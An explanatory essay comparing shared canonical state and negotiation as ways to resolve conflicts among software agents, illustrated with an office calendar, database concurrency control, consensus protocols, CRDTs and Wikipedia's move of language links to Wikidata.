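# Shared canonical state versus negotiation among agents as a remedy for conflict

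## Two ways to stop agents from working against each other

Software agents that work on the same information can undo or block one another's work. An *agent* is a program that acts on its own over time for a person or organisation, such as a simple bot that repairs links on Wikipedia or an assistant built on a large language model. The problem is old in computing, and teams of language-model agents have brought it back. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents working in parallel may act on out-of-date information, contradict one another or overwrite each other's progress.

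One remedy is to keep the disputed information in a single authoritative record, so that every agent works from the same *canonical state*, meaning the one version that all agents treat as correct, by agreement or because they have no choice. The other is to leave the information where it is and rely on *negotiation*, meaning any exchange of messages by which agents settle a conflict without a third party deciding for them. Real systems often mix the two, but the remedies remove different conflicts and have different drawbacks. A small invented example can show most of the differences.

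### One meeting room, two calendars

An office has one meeting room and two teams, sales and engineering. Each team has a scheduling assistant that keeps its own copy of the room's calendar and is instructed to cancel any booking that isn't in the calendar. On Monday the sales assistant books the room for Tuesday at ten, records the booking in its copy and invites five people, including an engineer. The engineering assistant processes the invitation, finds no matching entry in its copy and sends everyone a cancellation. On Wednesday the sales assistant cancels an engineering meeting for the same reason. These conflicts occur even though both assistants follow their instruction correctly and the teams never asked for the same hour.

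The obvious fix is to replace both copies with one calendar on one server. MIT's *Eventual Consistency*, a set of lecture notes, calls this the traditional approach to building a meeting scheduler. The server takes requests one at a time, checks each for a clash, answers yes or no, and updates the database before taking the next. This stops the mistaken cancellations because both assistants can find every booking.

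If both teams do want Tuesday at ten, though, one of them will lose the slot, possibly for no good reason. The server implicitly chooses the order of requests that come in together, according to the notes, so a routine status meeting can get the slot instead of a call with the firm's largest client because the meeting request arrived forty milliseconds earlier.

The server also does not resolve disputes in which agents want different values for the same setting. Suppose the calendar has a setting that shows or hides the titles of sales meetings. Sales wants them hidden because they name clients, while Engineering wants them visible to judge which meetings could move. Each team's assistant changes the setting back whenever it finds it changed. Each change is a valid request, so the server carries them all out in order. Bots on Wikipedia have similarly reverted one another's edits on shared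 pages.

Alternatively, the assistants can keep the two copies and exchange messages. Before booking Tuesday at ten, the sales assistant sends a proposal, and the engineering assistant either accepts it or offers eleven o'clock. Unlike a first-come server, negotiation lets the assistants compare how much each meeting matters and trade, with one team giving up Tuesday in return for Thursday.

The assistants still keep separate copies of the calendar. If a reply goes missing, the sales assistant cannot tell a refusal from a lost message or a failed machine, and the calendars may stop matching again. Traffic also grows with the number of assistants. If every assistant must be able to settle matters with every other, *n* assistants need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate channels, which means one channel for two assistants and 45 for ten. Agreement is not guaranteed either, since two assistants told not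 to give way can exchange proposals until Tuesday has passed.

### Three kinds of conflict

The office has had three different quarrels, and it helps to have a test for each.

The mistaken cancellations were a *copy conflict*, a dispute that exists only because copies of the same fact, stored in different places, differ. A dispute is a copy conflict if giving every agent the same up-to-date information, and changing nothing else, would end it.

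In a *resource conflict*, agents want more of something than there is. If two agents want the same meeting room on Tuesday at ten, perfect information does not resolve the conflict, but a second room would. To test whether a conflict is of this kind, we can therefore ask whether a larger supply would end it.

In a *conflict of aims*, agents want the same thing to be in different states, and the conflict remains after both tests. Both assistants have the correct value of the title setting, and extra rooms would not help, because the teams want opposite things done with the same titles.

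Running the tests in that order helps because one conflict can mask another. Two teams with stale calendars may quarrel over an hour that is free, or may discover only after merging their calendars that they both want it. The teams fighting over Tuesday want the room and don't care about the calendar entry itself, so a second room would end the dispute. Describing it as a disagreement about whether the entry should read "sales" or "engineering" could make it sound, wrongly, like a conflict of aims.

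A shared record removes a copy conflict because there is only one copy. It helps less with a resource conflict, where it prevents double bookings and gives the teams an orderly way to decide who goes without, but doesn't add any hours. With a conflict of aims, it mostly puts the dispute in one place.

Negotiation can do more than shared state when agents' goals conflict, though it has limits. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* sets out conditions for cooperation and shows that agents in fundamental conflict might still cooperate part of the way. In an office, for example, sales might agree to show the titles of internal meetings and hide only those that name a client. The paper also shows that in some borderline cases all the agents might prefer a deal that meets only some of their goals, even when a rational deal would meet all of them,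 so a partial settlement doesn't always mean that the bargaining failed.

### Record, write rule and deciding authority

"Centralised" is ambiguous because at least three things can be central, each without the others. The *record* is the stored information. The *write rule* determines which changes enter the canonical state and in what order. Examples include "first come, first served" and a lock, which gives one agent a temporary exclusive right to make changes. The *deciding authority* is the person, body or program entitled to settle what the canonical state should contain.

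The office server provides a single record and a single write rule, but nobody has the authority to decide whether the titles are visible, so the setting keeps switching back and forth. An office manager could end this by ruling that the titles stay hidden, provided that the write rule then rejects further changes from either assistant.

Meeting invitations show the reverse, with one authority and many records. *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009) defines how different calendar programs exchange them. Each participant's program stores its own copy of the meeting. The organizer has "complete control" over the master version, and attendees cannot change it directly. An attendee can accept or decline, ask for the latest version, or send a counter-proposal, which the organizer may turn down.

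A revision number keeps the copies in order. The organizer's program must raise it when certain details change, such as the meeting's time, and the copy with the highest number replaces all earlier ones. If two copies have the same number, the one with the later timestamp takes precedence. Attendees can bargain, but if the organizer refuses, the meeting stays unchanged.

Agents can share a write rule without sharing a record or an authority. The two office assistants could keep separate calendars and agree only that the request with the earlier timestamp wins, with ties going to engineering. Once both calendars have received the same requests, they will show the same bookings, without a central server or anyone ruling on individual cases. However, a booking remains provisional as long as a request with an earlier timestamp might still arrive.

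*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes a related distinction for language-model agents, between the information they can reach and the arrangement of who sends messages to whom, who decides, and how the results combine. It separates the two because if a new design changes both at once, nobody can tell which change helped. An organisation has the same problem if it merges its scattered calendars and appoints a manager to run the merged calendar in the same week.

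Their own experiment compared five arrangements on 100 prediction-market questions, with the same model and tools throughout. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping the two things apart than for any particular arrangement.

### Blackboards and contract nets

Artificial intelligence researchers built versions of both remedies decades ago. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) names Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed between 1971 and 1976, as the first *blackboard system*, in which independent programs cooperate by reading and writing one common data structure. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman and Lesser, 1975) explains that each program in Hearsay-II held one kind of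 knowledge, such as phonetics or syntax, and contributed by posting or revising hypotheses about the utterance. When one program proposed that a stretch of sound was a certain word, that change could activate another program to test whether the word fitted the sentence. The programs communicated only through the shared data structure and didn't need to know which others existed, so developers could add or replace one without rewriting the rest.

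A blackboard can hold conflicting entries, so it is not by itself a canonical state. Erman and Lesser designed theirs to hold competing hypotheses side by side, which is sensible for a system that is still guessing but useless for a room calendar. Sharing a board also doesn't settle who writes next. Corkill, in *Blackboard Systems*, imagines human specialists around a real blackboard and notes that having only one piece of chalk would impose some order but favour the fastest specialist over the most appropriate one. A first-come calendar has the same weakness. Blackboard systems therefore have a separate control component, which collects an estimate of what each waiting program would contribute and what resources it would use, then chooses one to run.

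Designers have since revived the idea for language models. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system whose agents communicate only through a shared board. A conflict-resolver agent looks for contradictions among the posted messages and names the agents involved, which then discuss the contradiction and post new messages. The system therefore still relies on discussion between agents to resolve contradictions, even though it is built around a shared record.

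The best-known early design without a common record is the contract net, which Smith (1980) developed in *The Contract Net Protocol* for networks of processors that share no memory. A node with a task to assign announces it, free and suitable nodes bid, and the announcing node awards the contract to the bidder or bidders it ranks highest. Smith simulated a network that tracked vehicle traffic, in which processing nodes needed sensors spread well over an area and sensor nodes needed a processor close by. Each side ranked its options by its own standard, and a contract required each to choose the other. Smith included this mutual selection in the definition of negotiation, along with local control, a two-way flow of information, and evaluation by each party from its own point of view.

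The contract net can also spread work unevenly, because a node with several outstanding bids may win several contracts at once and have to queue them. Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that break into fairly independent parts and need little global information. Booking a single meeting room is a poor fit, since everyone has to agree on whether the room is free.

### The two costs of a central record

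A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. When the office's calendar server goes down, neither team can book any hour, even one nobody else wants. If each team has its own assistant, losing one stops only that team. Smith claimed a similar advantage for the contract net, in which no node's failure can completely block the negotiation, and a node that has handed out a task can detect that a contractor has failed and announce the task again.

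Mieczkowski and colleagues expect a team in which one agent assigns all the tasks to be vulnerable to delay even without outright failure, because one slow member can hold up everyone. They weigh this against the heavier message traffic and greater risk of conflicting changes in teams that organise themselves.

*Concentration of power* is the ability of whoever controls the record, the write rule or the deciding authority to impose terms on those who depend on it. If engineering runs the calendar server, it can move its own requests to the front, read the client names in meeting titles or shut sales out altogether. Even if engineering intends no harm, a rule that rewards the earliest request favours the team with the faster assistant. Under Daboo's standard, the organizer of a meeting holds a small power of this kind, which most people tolerate because attendees can decline, but sales doesn't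 have that option if the building has only one meeting room.

Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the other. The office could run five servers under a consensus protocol, which lets several machines agree on one sequence of changes even if some of them fail. The calendar would then survive a breakdown, but if engineering owned all five servers, it would have as much power as before. Alternatively, a committee from both teams could take charge of the rules while the calendar still ran on a single machine that could fail.

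The same questions apply to databases, encyclopedias, package registries and teams of coding agents as to an office calendar. What kind of conflict was there? What exactly was centralized? Which conflicts ended, which remained, and what was given up? The remaining conflicts are the easiest to miss, because a conflict can move instead of ending. Two teams that share a calendar may stop fighting over bookings and start fighting over the rule that decides which bookings take priority. Someone who counted only cancelled meetings would wrongly conclude that the calendar had ended the conflict.

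## What databases show about when agreement is needed

Database researchers have worked out, often with proofs, when programs that share information must wait for one another and when they can act alone. Suppose an account holds 100, and two agents, A and B, each try to withdraw 80. The rule that the balance must never fall below zero is an *invariant*, a condition that must always hold. The account cannot cover both withdrawals, so this is a resource conflict, and a database can at best approve one and reject the other.

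### The lost update

Each agent reads the balance, checks that it is at least 80, writes back the balance minus 80 and pays out the cash. This works if one agent finishes before the other starts, but goes wrong if both read before either writes.

| Step | Action | Balance on record | Cash paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the balance and gets 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | B reads the balance and gets 100 | 100 | 0 |
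| 3 | A writes 20 and pays out 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | B writes 20 and pays out 80 | 20 | 160 |

The bank has paid 160 out of an account that held 100. This is a *lost update*, because B's write overwrote A's. An auditor who checked only the balance would find nothing wrong, since 20 is a legal balance. *SQL Access Patterns for Optimistic Concurrency Control* (2023) describes a similar case, in which withdrawals of 100 and 200 leave a balance of 900 instead of the correct 700. That error is the programmer's fault, for asking the database for too weak a form of protection.

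There was only one record, but each agent briefly held its own copy of the balance in memory, and B's copy was out of date by the time B acted on it. So a copy conflict can arise even with a single central record if the write rule accepts changes based on old readings. A stale check of this sort also contributed to the Amazon outage of October 2025.

### Serializability

Databases group an agent's reads and writes into a *transaction*. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines a transaction as a set of actions that takes the database from one consistent state to another. Transactions may overlap in time, and their execution is *serializable* if it is equivalent to running them one at a time in some order.

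Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, express this by treating each transaction as a function that turns one state of the database into another. If the database starts in state *d* and runs transactions A and B, the final state must be either B(A(*d*)) or A(B(*d*)). In the account example, the state is the balance and the cash paid out, starting at (100, 0). If A goes first, the state becomes (20, 80), and the balance is then too low for B, which changes nothing. If B goes first, the final state is the same, but B's withdrawal succeeds instead of A's. The lost update ended at (20, 160), which neither order can produce.

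Berenson and colleagues use a test that doesn't depend on the totals. Two actions conflict if they belong to different transactions, touch the same item, and at least one of them is a write. The transaction whose action came first must also come first in any equivalent serial order. In the table, A read the balance before B wrote it, so A must come before B. But B read the balance before A wrote it, so B must also come before A. No order satisfies both, so the execution is not serializable.

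Programmers like serializability because it lets them check each transaction by itself. If every transaction preserves the invariants when it runs alone, then any serial run preserves them, and so does any serializable one. But serializability doesn't determine which order the database picks. It guarantees that only one agent gets 80, but whether A or B gets it may depend on which request arrived first, as with the office calendar.

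### Waiting and retrying

A lock on the balance prevents the lost update. A takes the lock, reads 100, writes 20, pays out and releases the lock. B, which requested the lock a moment after A, waits until A releases it, then reads 20 and does not pay out.

The timing of the agents' locks matters. Most databases distinguish a shared lock for reading, which several transactions can hold at once, from an exclusive lock for writing. If A and B both read 100 and keep their shared locks, neither can obtain the exclusive lock it needs to write. Each waits for the other, which is a *deadlock*, and the database has to cancel one of them. Transactions that touch several items also need a rule about releasing locks. Under *two-phase locking*, a transaction that has released any lock may not request another. Berenson and colleagues cite the basic theorem that this rule guarantees serializability if every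 transaction locks each item before reading or writing it.

A lock makes withdrawals from the same account wait for one another. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) point out in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* that if each withdrawal takes *d* seconds, the account can handle at most 1/*d* withdrawals per second. At 50 milliseconds each, the limit is 20 per second, however many servers the bank buys. The holder of a lock must also release it promptly, and language-model agents sometimes mishandle locks.

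Kung and Robinson's main complaint was that locks are often unnecessary. If two processes each pick one of *n* records at random, they need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions. With 10,000 accounts, nearly all the locking protects against collisions that would not have happened. Even a transaction that only reads incurs the locking overhead.

They proposed *optimistic concurrency control*, a write rule that lets everyone read freely and rejects a change if the state has moved since its author read it. A transaction has up to three phases:

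1. In the read phase, A and B both read 100, and each writes 20 to a private copy.
2. In the validation phase, the database checks whether another transaction has changed anything that this one read. A asks first and passes.
3. In the write phase, A's private copy becomes the official balance.

When B asks for validation, the database finds that A has changed the balance since B read it. B has to discard its work and start again, and this time it reads 20. B must not hand over any cash before validation, because the database can discard a private copy but can't recall money. For this reason, Kung and Robinson treat even returning an answer to a query as a kind of write.

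Optimistic control makes agents repeat work when their transactions conflict. Suppose ten agents read a well-funded account at the same moment, and all those that fail try again together. Ten try and one succeeds, then nine try and one succeeds, and so on, for a total of 55 attempts to make ten withdrawals. For *k* agents the total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2. A transaction may fail every time. Kung and Robinson's solution lets a transaction that keeps failing run once more while the database holds back all other writes, which amounts to locking the whole database. Optimistic control therefore suits work that is easy to repeat and seldom conflicts, while locks suit a busy account.

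### One record on several machines

So far the balance has been stored on one machine, and nobody can withdraw anything if that machine fails. To avoid this, several servers can maintain the canonical state together under a consensus protocol. The best-known is Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which has a reputation for being hard to understand. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which was designed as a simpler alternative. In its study, 43 students were taught both protocols, and 33 of them then did better on questions about Raft than on questions about Paxos.

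In Raft, each server stores a log, a numbered list of commands, and the protocol keeps the logs in agreement.

1. The servers elect a leader. Raft divides time into numbered terms. A server that hears nothing from a leader for a random interval, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server can vote only once per term, so at most one candidate can win a majority.
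2. A sends the leader a command, "withdraw 80 if the balance is at least 80". The leader adds it to its log and sends it to the other servers.
3. Each server adds the command to its own log if the preceding entry matches the leader's. If it doesn't match, the leader goes back to the last point where the logs agree and replaces everything after it.
4. Once a majority of the servers, including the leader, have stored the command, it counts as committed. The leader carries it out and replies to A.
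5. The other servers carry out the same commands in the same order. If B's command comes next in the log, every server records a payment to A and a refusal to B.

Under the majority rule, a group of 2*f* + 1 servers can still commit changes after *f* of them crash, because the remaining *f* + 1 form a majority. Three servers can therefore tolerate one crash, and five can tolerate two. Adding a fourth server to a group of three doesn't let it tolerate a second crash, because a majority of four is three.

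Majorities also protect changes that the servers have already made. Two majorities have 2*f* + 2 members between them, one more than the number of servers, so they must have at least one server in common. When a leader crashes, its successor needs votes from a majority, and at least one of those voters has stored A's committed withdrawal. Servers don't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own, so no candidate can win without A's withdrawal in its log. (A new leader needs some extra care with entries left over from earlier terms. It can't treat them as committed just because a majority has stored them, and must first commit an entry of its own.)

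Consensus on the order of commands doesn't prevent lost updates. If A and B both read a balance of 100 and each submits "set the balance to 20", Raft will copy both commands in the same order to every server, and one update will be lost on all of them. To prevent this, the command has to include a condition on the balance, such as "set the balance to 20 if it is still 100".

### When the network splits

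Suppose three of the bank's five servers are in Frankfurt and two are in Singapore, and the link between the cities fails. The Frankfurt servers are a majority, so they carry on. The Singapore servers still work, but they can't commit anything, so customers who can reach only Singapore have to wait.

No cleverer protocol can avoid this without giving up something else. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together, which gave the *CAP theorem* its name. Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, using narrow definitions of all three terms:

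- *Consistency* means that all operations fit into a single order in which each appears to happen at one instant, as if one machine had handled them one at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must return that write's value or a later one.
- *Availability* means that every request received by a working server eventually gets a response.
- *Partition tolerance* means that the other guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between servers.

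Their main theorem concerns an asynchronous network, in which servers have no clocks and a message may take any length of time. In such a network, no algorithm can provide a shared value for reading and writing that is both available and consistent in every fair execution, including those in which messages go missing. (An execution is fair, roughly, if every working part of the system keeps getting its turn.)

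The account example illustrates the proof. While the link is down, A successfully withdraws 80 in Frankfurt. B then asks a server in Singapore for the balance. That server has received no messages, just as if A had withdrawn nothing, so if it answers, it must return 100, which is wrong. If it waits for news from Frankfurt, it may wait forever. During a split, a system must therefore either leave some requests unanswered or risk giving some wrong answers.

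Under the CAP theorem, a designer must choose between consistency and availability when the network loses messages. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* describes partition tolerance as a statement about the underlying network, unlike the other two properties. The common summary, "choose two out of three", wrongly suggests that a designer could decide not to have network failures.

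The theorem also doesn't force a system to give wrong answers while the network is delivering every message, provided servers can measure time. A server with a timer and a known limit on message delay can conclude that a message is lost. It can then give correct answers whenever all messages arrive and return old data only when some don't. Gilbert and Lynch show that this compromise is impossible without clocks, because a server cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one.

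The result also does not apply to services whose servers have nothing to coordinate, such as one that returns the first hundred decimal places of pi. Designers can make different choices for different data within one system. An online shop might let customers fill their carts during a network failure, at the risk of losing a recent change, but require consistency for billing.

The theorem also allows for central records. Gilbert and Lynch's example of a consistent system that tolerates partitions is a single server that holds the value and answers everyone's requests. Anyone cut off from it has to wait. Negotiating agents would have to wait too, because those in Frankfurt and Singapore need the same broken link to bargain over the 100. Agreement is harder to achieve than a shared value. Gilbert and Lynch cite a 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson that, in an asynchronous network, no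 protocol can guarantee that its participants will agree and finish if even one of them might crash. Practical protocols such as Raft never let servers commit contradictory entries, but they make progress only when the network works well enough for long enough.

### When no agreement is needed

Researchers have also looked for information that separate servers can change freely and combine later. A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, is designed for this. In *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018) require that any copy accept changes without coordinating with the others, and that any two copies that have received the same set of changes end up in the same state. Almeida (2023) explains in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* that the order in which the changes arrive does not affect the result.

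The like counter on a social media post is an example. Suppose a server in Frankfurt receives three likes and one in Singapore receives two while the link between them is down. If each server stored a single total and the later write replaced the earlier one, the merged count would be three or two. Instead, each server can store a pair of numbers, one for likes received in Frankfurt and one for those received in Singapore, and increase only its own. Frankfurt then has (3, 0) and Singapore has (0, 2). To merge the pairs, a server takes the larger number in each position, which gives (3, 2), or five likes. Merging in the other direction gives the same result, and so does merging twice, so delayed or repeated messages do not make the final count wrong.

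For the account, the same technique prevents the lost update but does not enforce the bank's rule. Suppose each server records its own withdrawals. While the link is down, Frankfurt pays A 80, Singapore pays B 80, and each server shows a legal balance of 20. When the link returns, the servers merge their records correctly, and both show a balance of −60, which breaks the rule.

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) presents a version of the *CALM theorem*, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", which states that a program can produce consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never withdraw one. In symbols, if the set of facts *S* is contained in *T*, then the program's output *P*(*S*) is contained in *P*(*T*). "Has anyone liked this post?" is a monotonic question because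 no later like can turn a yes into a no. "Is there still 80 in the account?" is not monotonic because a withdrawal that the server hasn't yet received could change the answer.

Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two tasks in computer systems, detecting deadlocks and deleting unused data. Several machines can detect a deadlock by sharing records of which transactions are waiting for which. Once a machine finds a circle of waiting transactions, no further record of who is waiting can undo that finding, so the machine doesn't need to check with the others. Deleting unused data is harder because a machine may find no reference to an object in the records it has, while another machine whose records haven't arrived holds one. The machine must confirm that it has all the records before it can safely delete the object.

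Sometimes a redesign makes a program monotonic. In a shopping cart, an instruction to remove an item causes trouble if it reaches a server before the instruction to add it. The remedy is to keep separate lists of additions and removals, and never delete anything from either. Checkout still needs coordination, since a server might process it before some of the changes have arrived. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a later design that deals with this too. The customer's browser sends a list of all its earlier changes with the checkout request, and each server waits until it has received everything on the list.

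The theorem's original proof covered only a restricted class of programs. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) remarks of both CALM and CAP that "the folklore outgrew the proofs", and proves a more general version that includes programs with several permissible outcomes. The paper also identifies what coordination has to do, which is to enforce *commitments*, irrevocable decisions that rule out a possibility which no remaining possibility includes. Suppose two of three votes in an election are in. If both are for the same candidate, announcing the winner is not a commitment, because the third vote can't change the result. If they are split, closing the polls early is a commitment, because the third vote would have decided the election. Paying A from the account is also a commitment, because it rules out paying B.

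### Testing the rule and the change together

Invariants provide a more direct test of when agreement is needed. Bailis and colleagues call a set of transactions *invariant confluent* if merging two valid states always gives another valid state, whenever servers can reach both from a common starting point by transactions and merges that keep every intermediate state valid. They prove that a system can keep its invariants, stay available and bring its copies together without coordination if and only if its transactions have this property.

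The account starts at 100, and its balance must not fall below zero. If two servers each allow a withdrawal of 80, each records a valid balance of 20, but merging the two withdrawals gives −60, so withdrawals need coordination. Deposits need no coordination because adding money on both servers can't push a positive balance below zero. Whether coordination is needed depends on both the invariant and the type of change, as a selection of the results shows.

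| Invariant | Change | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| A number stays above a minimum | Increase it | Yes |
| A number stays above a minimum | Decrease it | No |
| A number stays below a maximum | Increase it | No |
| Every ID is unique | Add a record with a particular ID | No |
| Every ID is unique | Add a record with any unused ID | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
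| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees | Yes |

So even a like-counter would need coordination if the site promised to stop at exactly 1,000 likes. The rows on IDs are useful for designing a registry. If two servers can each give out ID 5, they may assign it twice. But if one server has the even numbers and the other the odd ones, each can hand out new IDs indefinitely without contacting the other. They need to coordinate when someone wants a particular ID.

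Bailis and colleagues also measured how much avoiding coordination increases throughput. In a test on eight servers, transactions that each wrote a single item ran at over 12 million per second without coordination and about 1.1 million with locks. When transactions had to write to several servers, the locking system's throughput fell by a factor of more than a thousand. Distance also limits throughput. Using measured network delays, they calculated that transactions coordinated between Virginia and Oregon could change the same item at most about 12 times per second, and those coordinated across eight locations around the world about twice per second.

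They then applied their test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve invariants needed no coordination. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. Their system gave each new order a temporary ID, did nearly all the work under that ID, and took the real number from a counter on a single server at the last moment. On eight servers it processed up to 640,000 new orders per second, while a locking version levelled off at 40,000. Their system spent less than 0.2% of its running time waiting for the counter.

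On 200 servers the system reached 12.7 million new orders per second, 25 times the best result other groups had published. The researchers used published figures for this comparison because they didn't run the locking version at that scale. They also chose conditions in which coordination slows the system considerably. When they spread the orders over more warehouses, the locking version's throughput more than doubled, to 87,000, and they acknowledge that coordination doesn't have to be a bottleneck when transactions rarely touch the same data. The comparison on eight servers is fairer, and it still shows a large gain from coordinating over one number instead of the whole order.

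### Splitting the account

Withdrawals need coordination because, without it, one server has no record of what the other has already paid out. *Escrow* removes much of that dependence by dividing the money in advance. If agents A and B each get a budget of 50 from the 100 and stay within it, they can't overspend the total, whatever the order of their withdrawals and even if the network fails. Bailis and colleagues describe a $100 balance divided among five servers, each of which can pay out $20 alone and contact the others when it needs more.

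With budgets of 50 each, neither agent can withdraw 80 alone. A has to ask B for 30, and if B agrees, the budgets become 80 and 20. B should reduce its budget before it tells A to go ahead, so that if the message is lost, the 30 sits idle for a while instead of being available to both. Escrow works much better for small withdrawals. If the agents withdraw 5 at a time, each can make ten withdrawals before it has to contact the other.

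Dividing the balance into budgets can leave money with the wrong agent. With budgets of 50, A can't withdraw 60 even while the account still holds the full 100, and if the network has split, A can't borrow the missing 10 either. With more agents, the shares are smaller and the problem is more frequent. Gilbert and Lynch use an airline booking system to describe another way to coordinate only when supplies run low. While most seats are free, the system can work with slightly old information, because a few extra bookings won't fill the plane. It requires more accurate information as the plane fills up.

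A business can also accept the occasional mistake and make up for it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shop that sells an item without first coordinating with its inventory system. If the item is out of stock, the shop sends an apology and a coupon. A bank could similarly pay both A and B and recover the 60 later. This would replace the rule that the balance never falls below zero with the weaker rule that any overdraft gets repaid. The weaker rule is sensible only if the bank can find B and B can pay.

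Escrow doesn't remove the shortage, but it changes when the agents have to deal with it. Someone has to decide in advance that each agent gets 50, and after that they no longer compete over every withdrawal. The agents can negotiate the shares, or the account's owner can set them. An agent with larger bills may well object to an equal split.

### Agents that disagree or cheat

All of these methods assume that the parties know the rules beforehand. Bailis and colleagues say their analysis protects only the invariants programmers supply. If an invariant is wrong or missing, the database may produce wrong results without warning. They advise programmers who can't be sure of their invariants to use serializable transactions. They found that writing invariants down took some effort but was feasible for the applications they studied. Those applications had specifications that someone had already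 agreed on. If A and B belong to different companies, one company may accept a day's overdraft to pay an urgent bill while the other allows none. The database can enforce either rule, but database theory provides no way to choose between them.

Serializability doesn't settle such a dispute either. Kung and Robinson assume that each transaction is correct by itself, so a foolish payment of 80 can be as serializable as a wise one. Opposed instructions cause no technical error. Under optimistic concurrency control, the two office assistants could still switch the meeting titles on and off forever, because whenever the database rejects a change as out of date, the assistant only has to read the new value and try again.

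The methods also assume that the parties follow the protocol. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft for servers that fail by stopping, and one dishonest server can defeat it. Suppose that, of five servers, two honest ones vote for one candidate and two for another. If the fifth votes for both, each candidate gets three votes and becomes leader in the same term. Consensus protocols that tolerate dishonest servers need at least 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, compared with 2*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* crashes.

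More servers don't help when an agent obeys every technical rule but lies about what it needs. Under escrow, A might ask B for 30 it doesn't need yet, to avoid asking later. The bank can stop A from spending more than its budget, but it can't check whether A needed the extra 30.

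## Wikipedia's language links and Wikidata

Wikipedia's language editions are separate websites with their own articles, editors and rules. Links beside each article lead to articles on the same subject in other languages. Until 2013, every article contained its own list of these links, and bots did much of the updating. The editions then replaced these separate lists with one shared list per subject in Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit.

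Wikipedia's bots undid one another's edits in those years. Researchers disagree about how much of this was conflict, so it isn't obvious that Wikidata resolved a conflict.

### Every article listed all the others

In the old design, the links were lines of text at the bottom of each article. The English article on Rome had one line for the Italian article, one for the French and so on, and each of those articles had a line linking back. Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014), in *Wikidata*, counted 207 articles on Rome, each listing the 206 others, which made 42,642 lines.

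If *n* editions have an article on a subject, each article lists the other *n* − 1, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) lines in total. That is twice the number of channels *n* negotiating assistants would need, because each pair of articles needs a line in each direction. A central list needs only one line per article.

| | Lists in every article | One central list |
|---|---|---|
| Lines for *n* articles | *n*(*n* − 1) | *n* |
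| Lines for Rome's 207 articles | 42,642 | 207 |
| New lines when a 208th article appears | 414 | 1 |
| Lines to correct when one article changes its title | 206 | 1 |

Of the 414 new lines, 207 are in the new article and one is in each of the 207 existing articles. By the end of 2012, language links took up more text than the articles themselves in 66 of Wikipedia's 287 editions.

The language links in the Rome articles all recorded the same fact, which articles are about Rome, so the copies could differ in thousands of places. If an editor renamed the Italian article, the 206 others still listed the old title until someone, usually a bot, corrected them.

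### Moving the lists

The move took about five months and had an awkward period in the middle when both designs were running.

1. Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in October 2012. At first, editors could do little more than create *items*, pages that each stand for one subject, and connect them to Wikipedia articles. By January 2013 they had created more than three million.
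2. In January the Hungarian edition began to display links from Wikidata, and the Hebrew and Italian editions followed. English Wikipedia joined in February and all the others in March.
3. The old lines in the articles continued to work, so readers saw links from both sources and no article lost its links on the day of the switch.
4. Bots then deleted the old lines wherever Wikidata had made them redundant, more than 240 million in all.

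The overlap protected readers but created a problem with bots. Jarry1250 (2013) reported in *Wikidata team targets English Wikipedia deployment* that the first editions to switch were reluctant to delete the old lines, because a bot whose owner hadn't adapted it to Wikidata might put them back. Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a proposal put to the editors of the English edition, would have barred bots from restoring deleted links. Volunteers would contact the bots' owners before the switch, and administrators could block any bot that still hadn't changed after a reasonable time. Besides creating a central record, the switch therefore required every agent that had maintained the copies to stop, or the copies would have returned.

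The same proposal opposed edits that only deleted links. English Wikipedia would have over four million such edits, and readers would notice no difference.

About two weeks after that discussion was due to close, Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia's German chapter, asked for permission to do the deletions with a bot called Addbot. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how it worked. For each article, Addbot checked whether Wikidata had a matching item, fetched the item's list of links, and deleted those links from the article. It left any link that Wikidata lacked in the article, so that the link would not be lost.

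On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group must approve each task before a bot may carry it out on articles. The group approved Addbot within two days. Shoreland also sought approval from other editions and from Wikidata, and set up a public page to track the permissions and the bot's progress. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot reversed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia.

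By February 2014 Wikidata held about 36 million language links, roughly one for every seven lines the bots had deleted. This reduction is much smaller than the factor of 206 for Rome because most subjects have articles in only a few languages.

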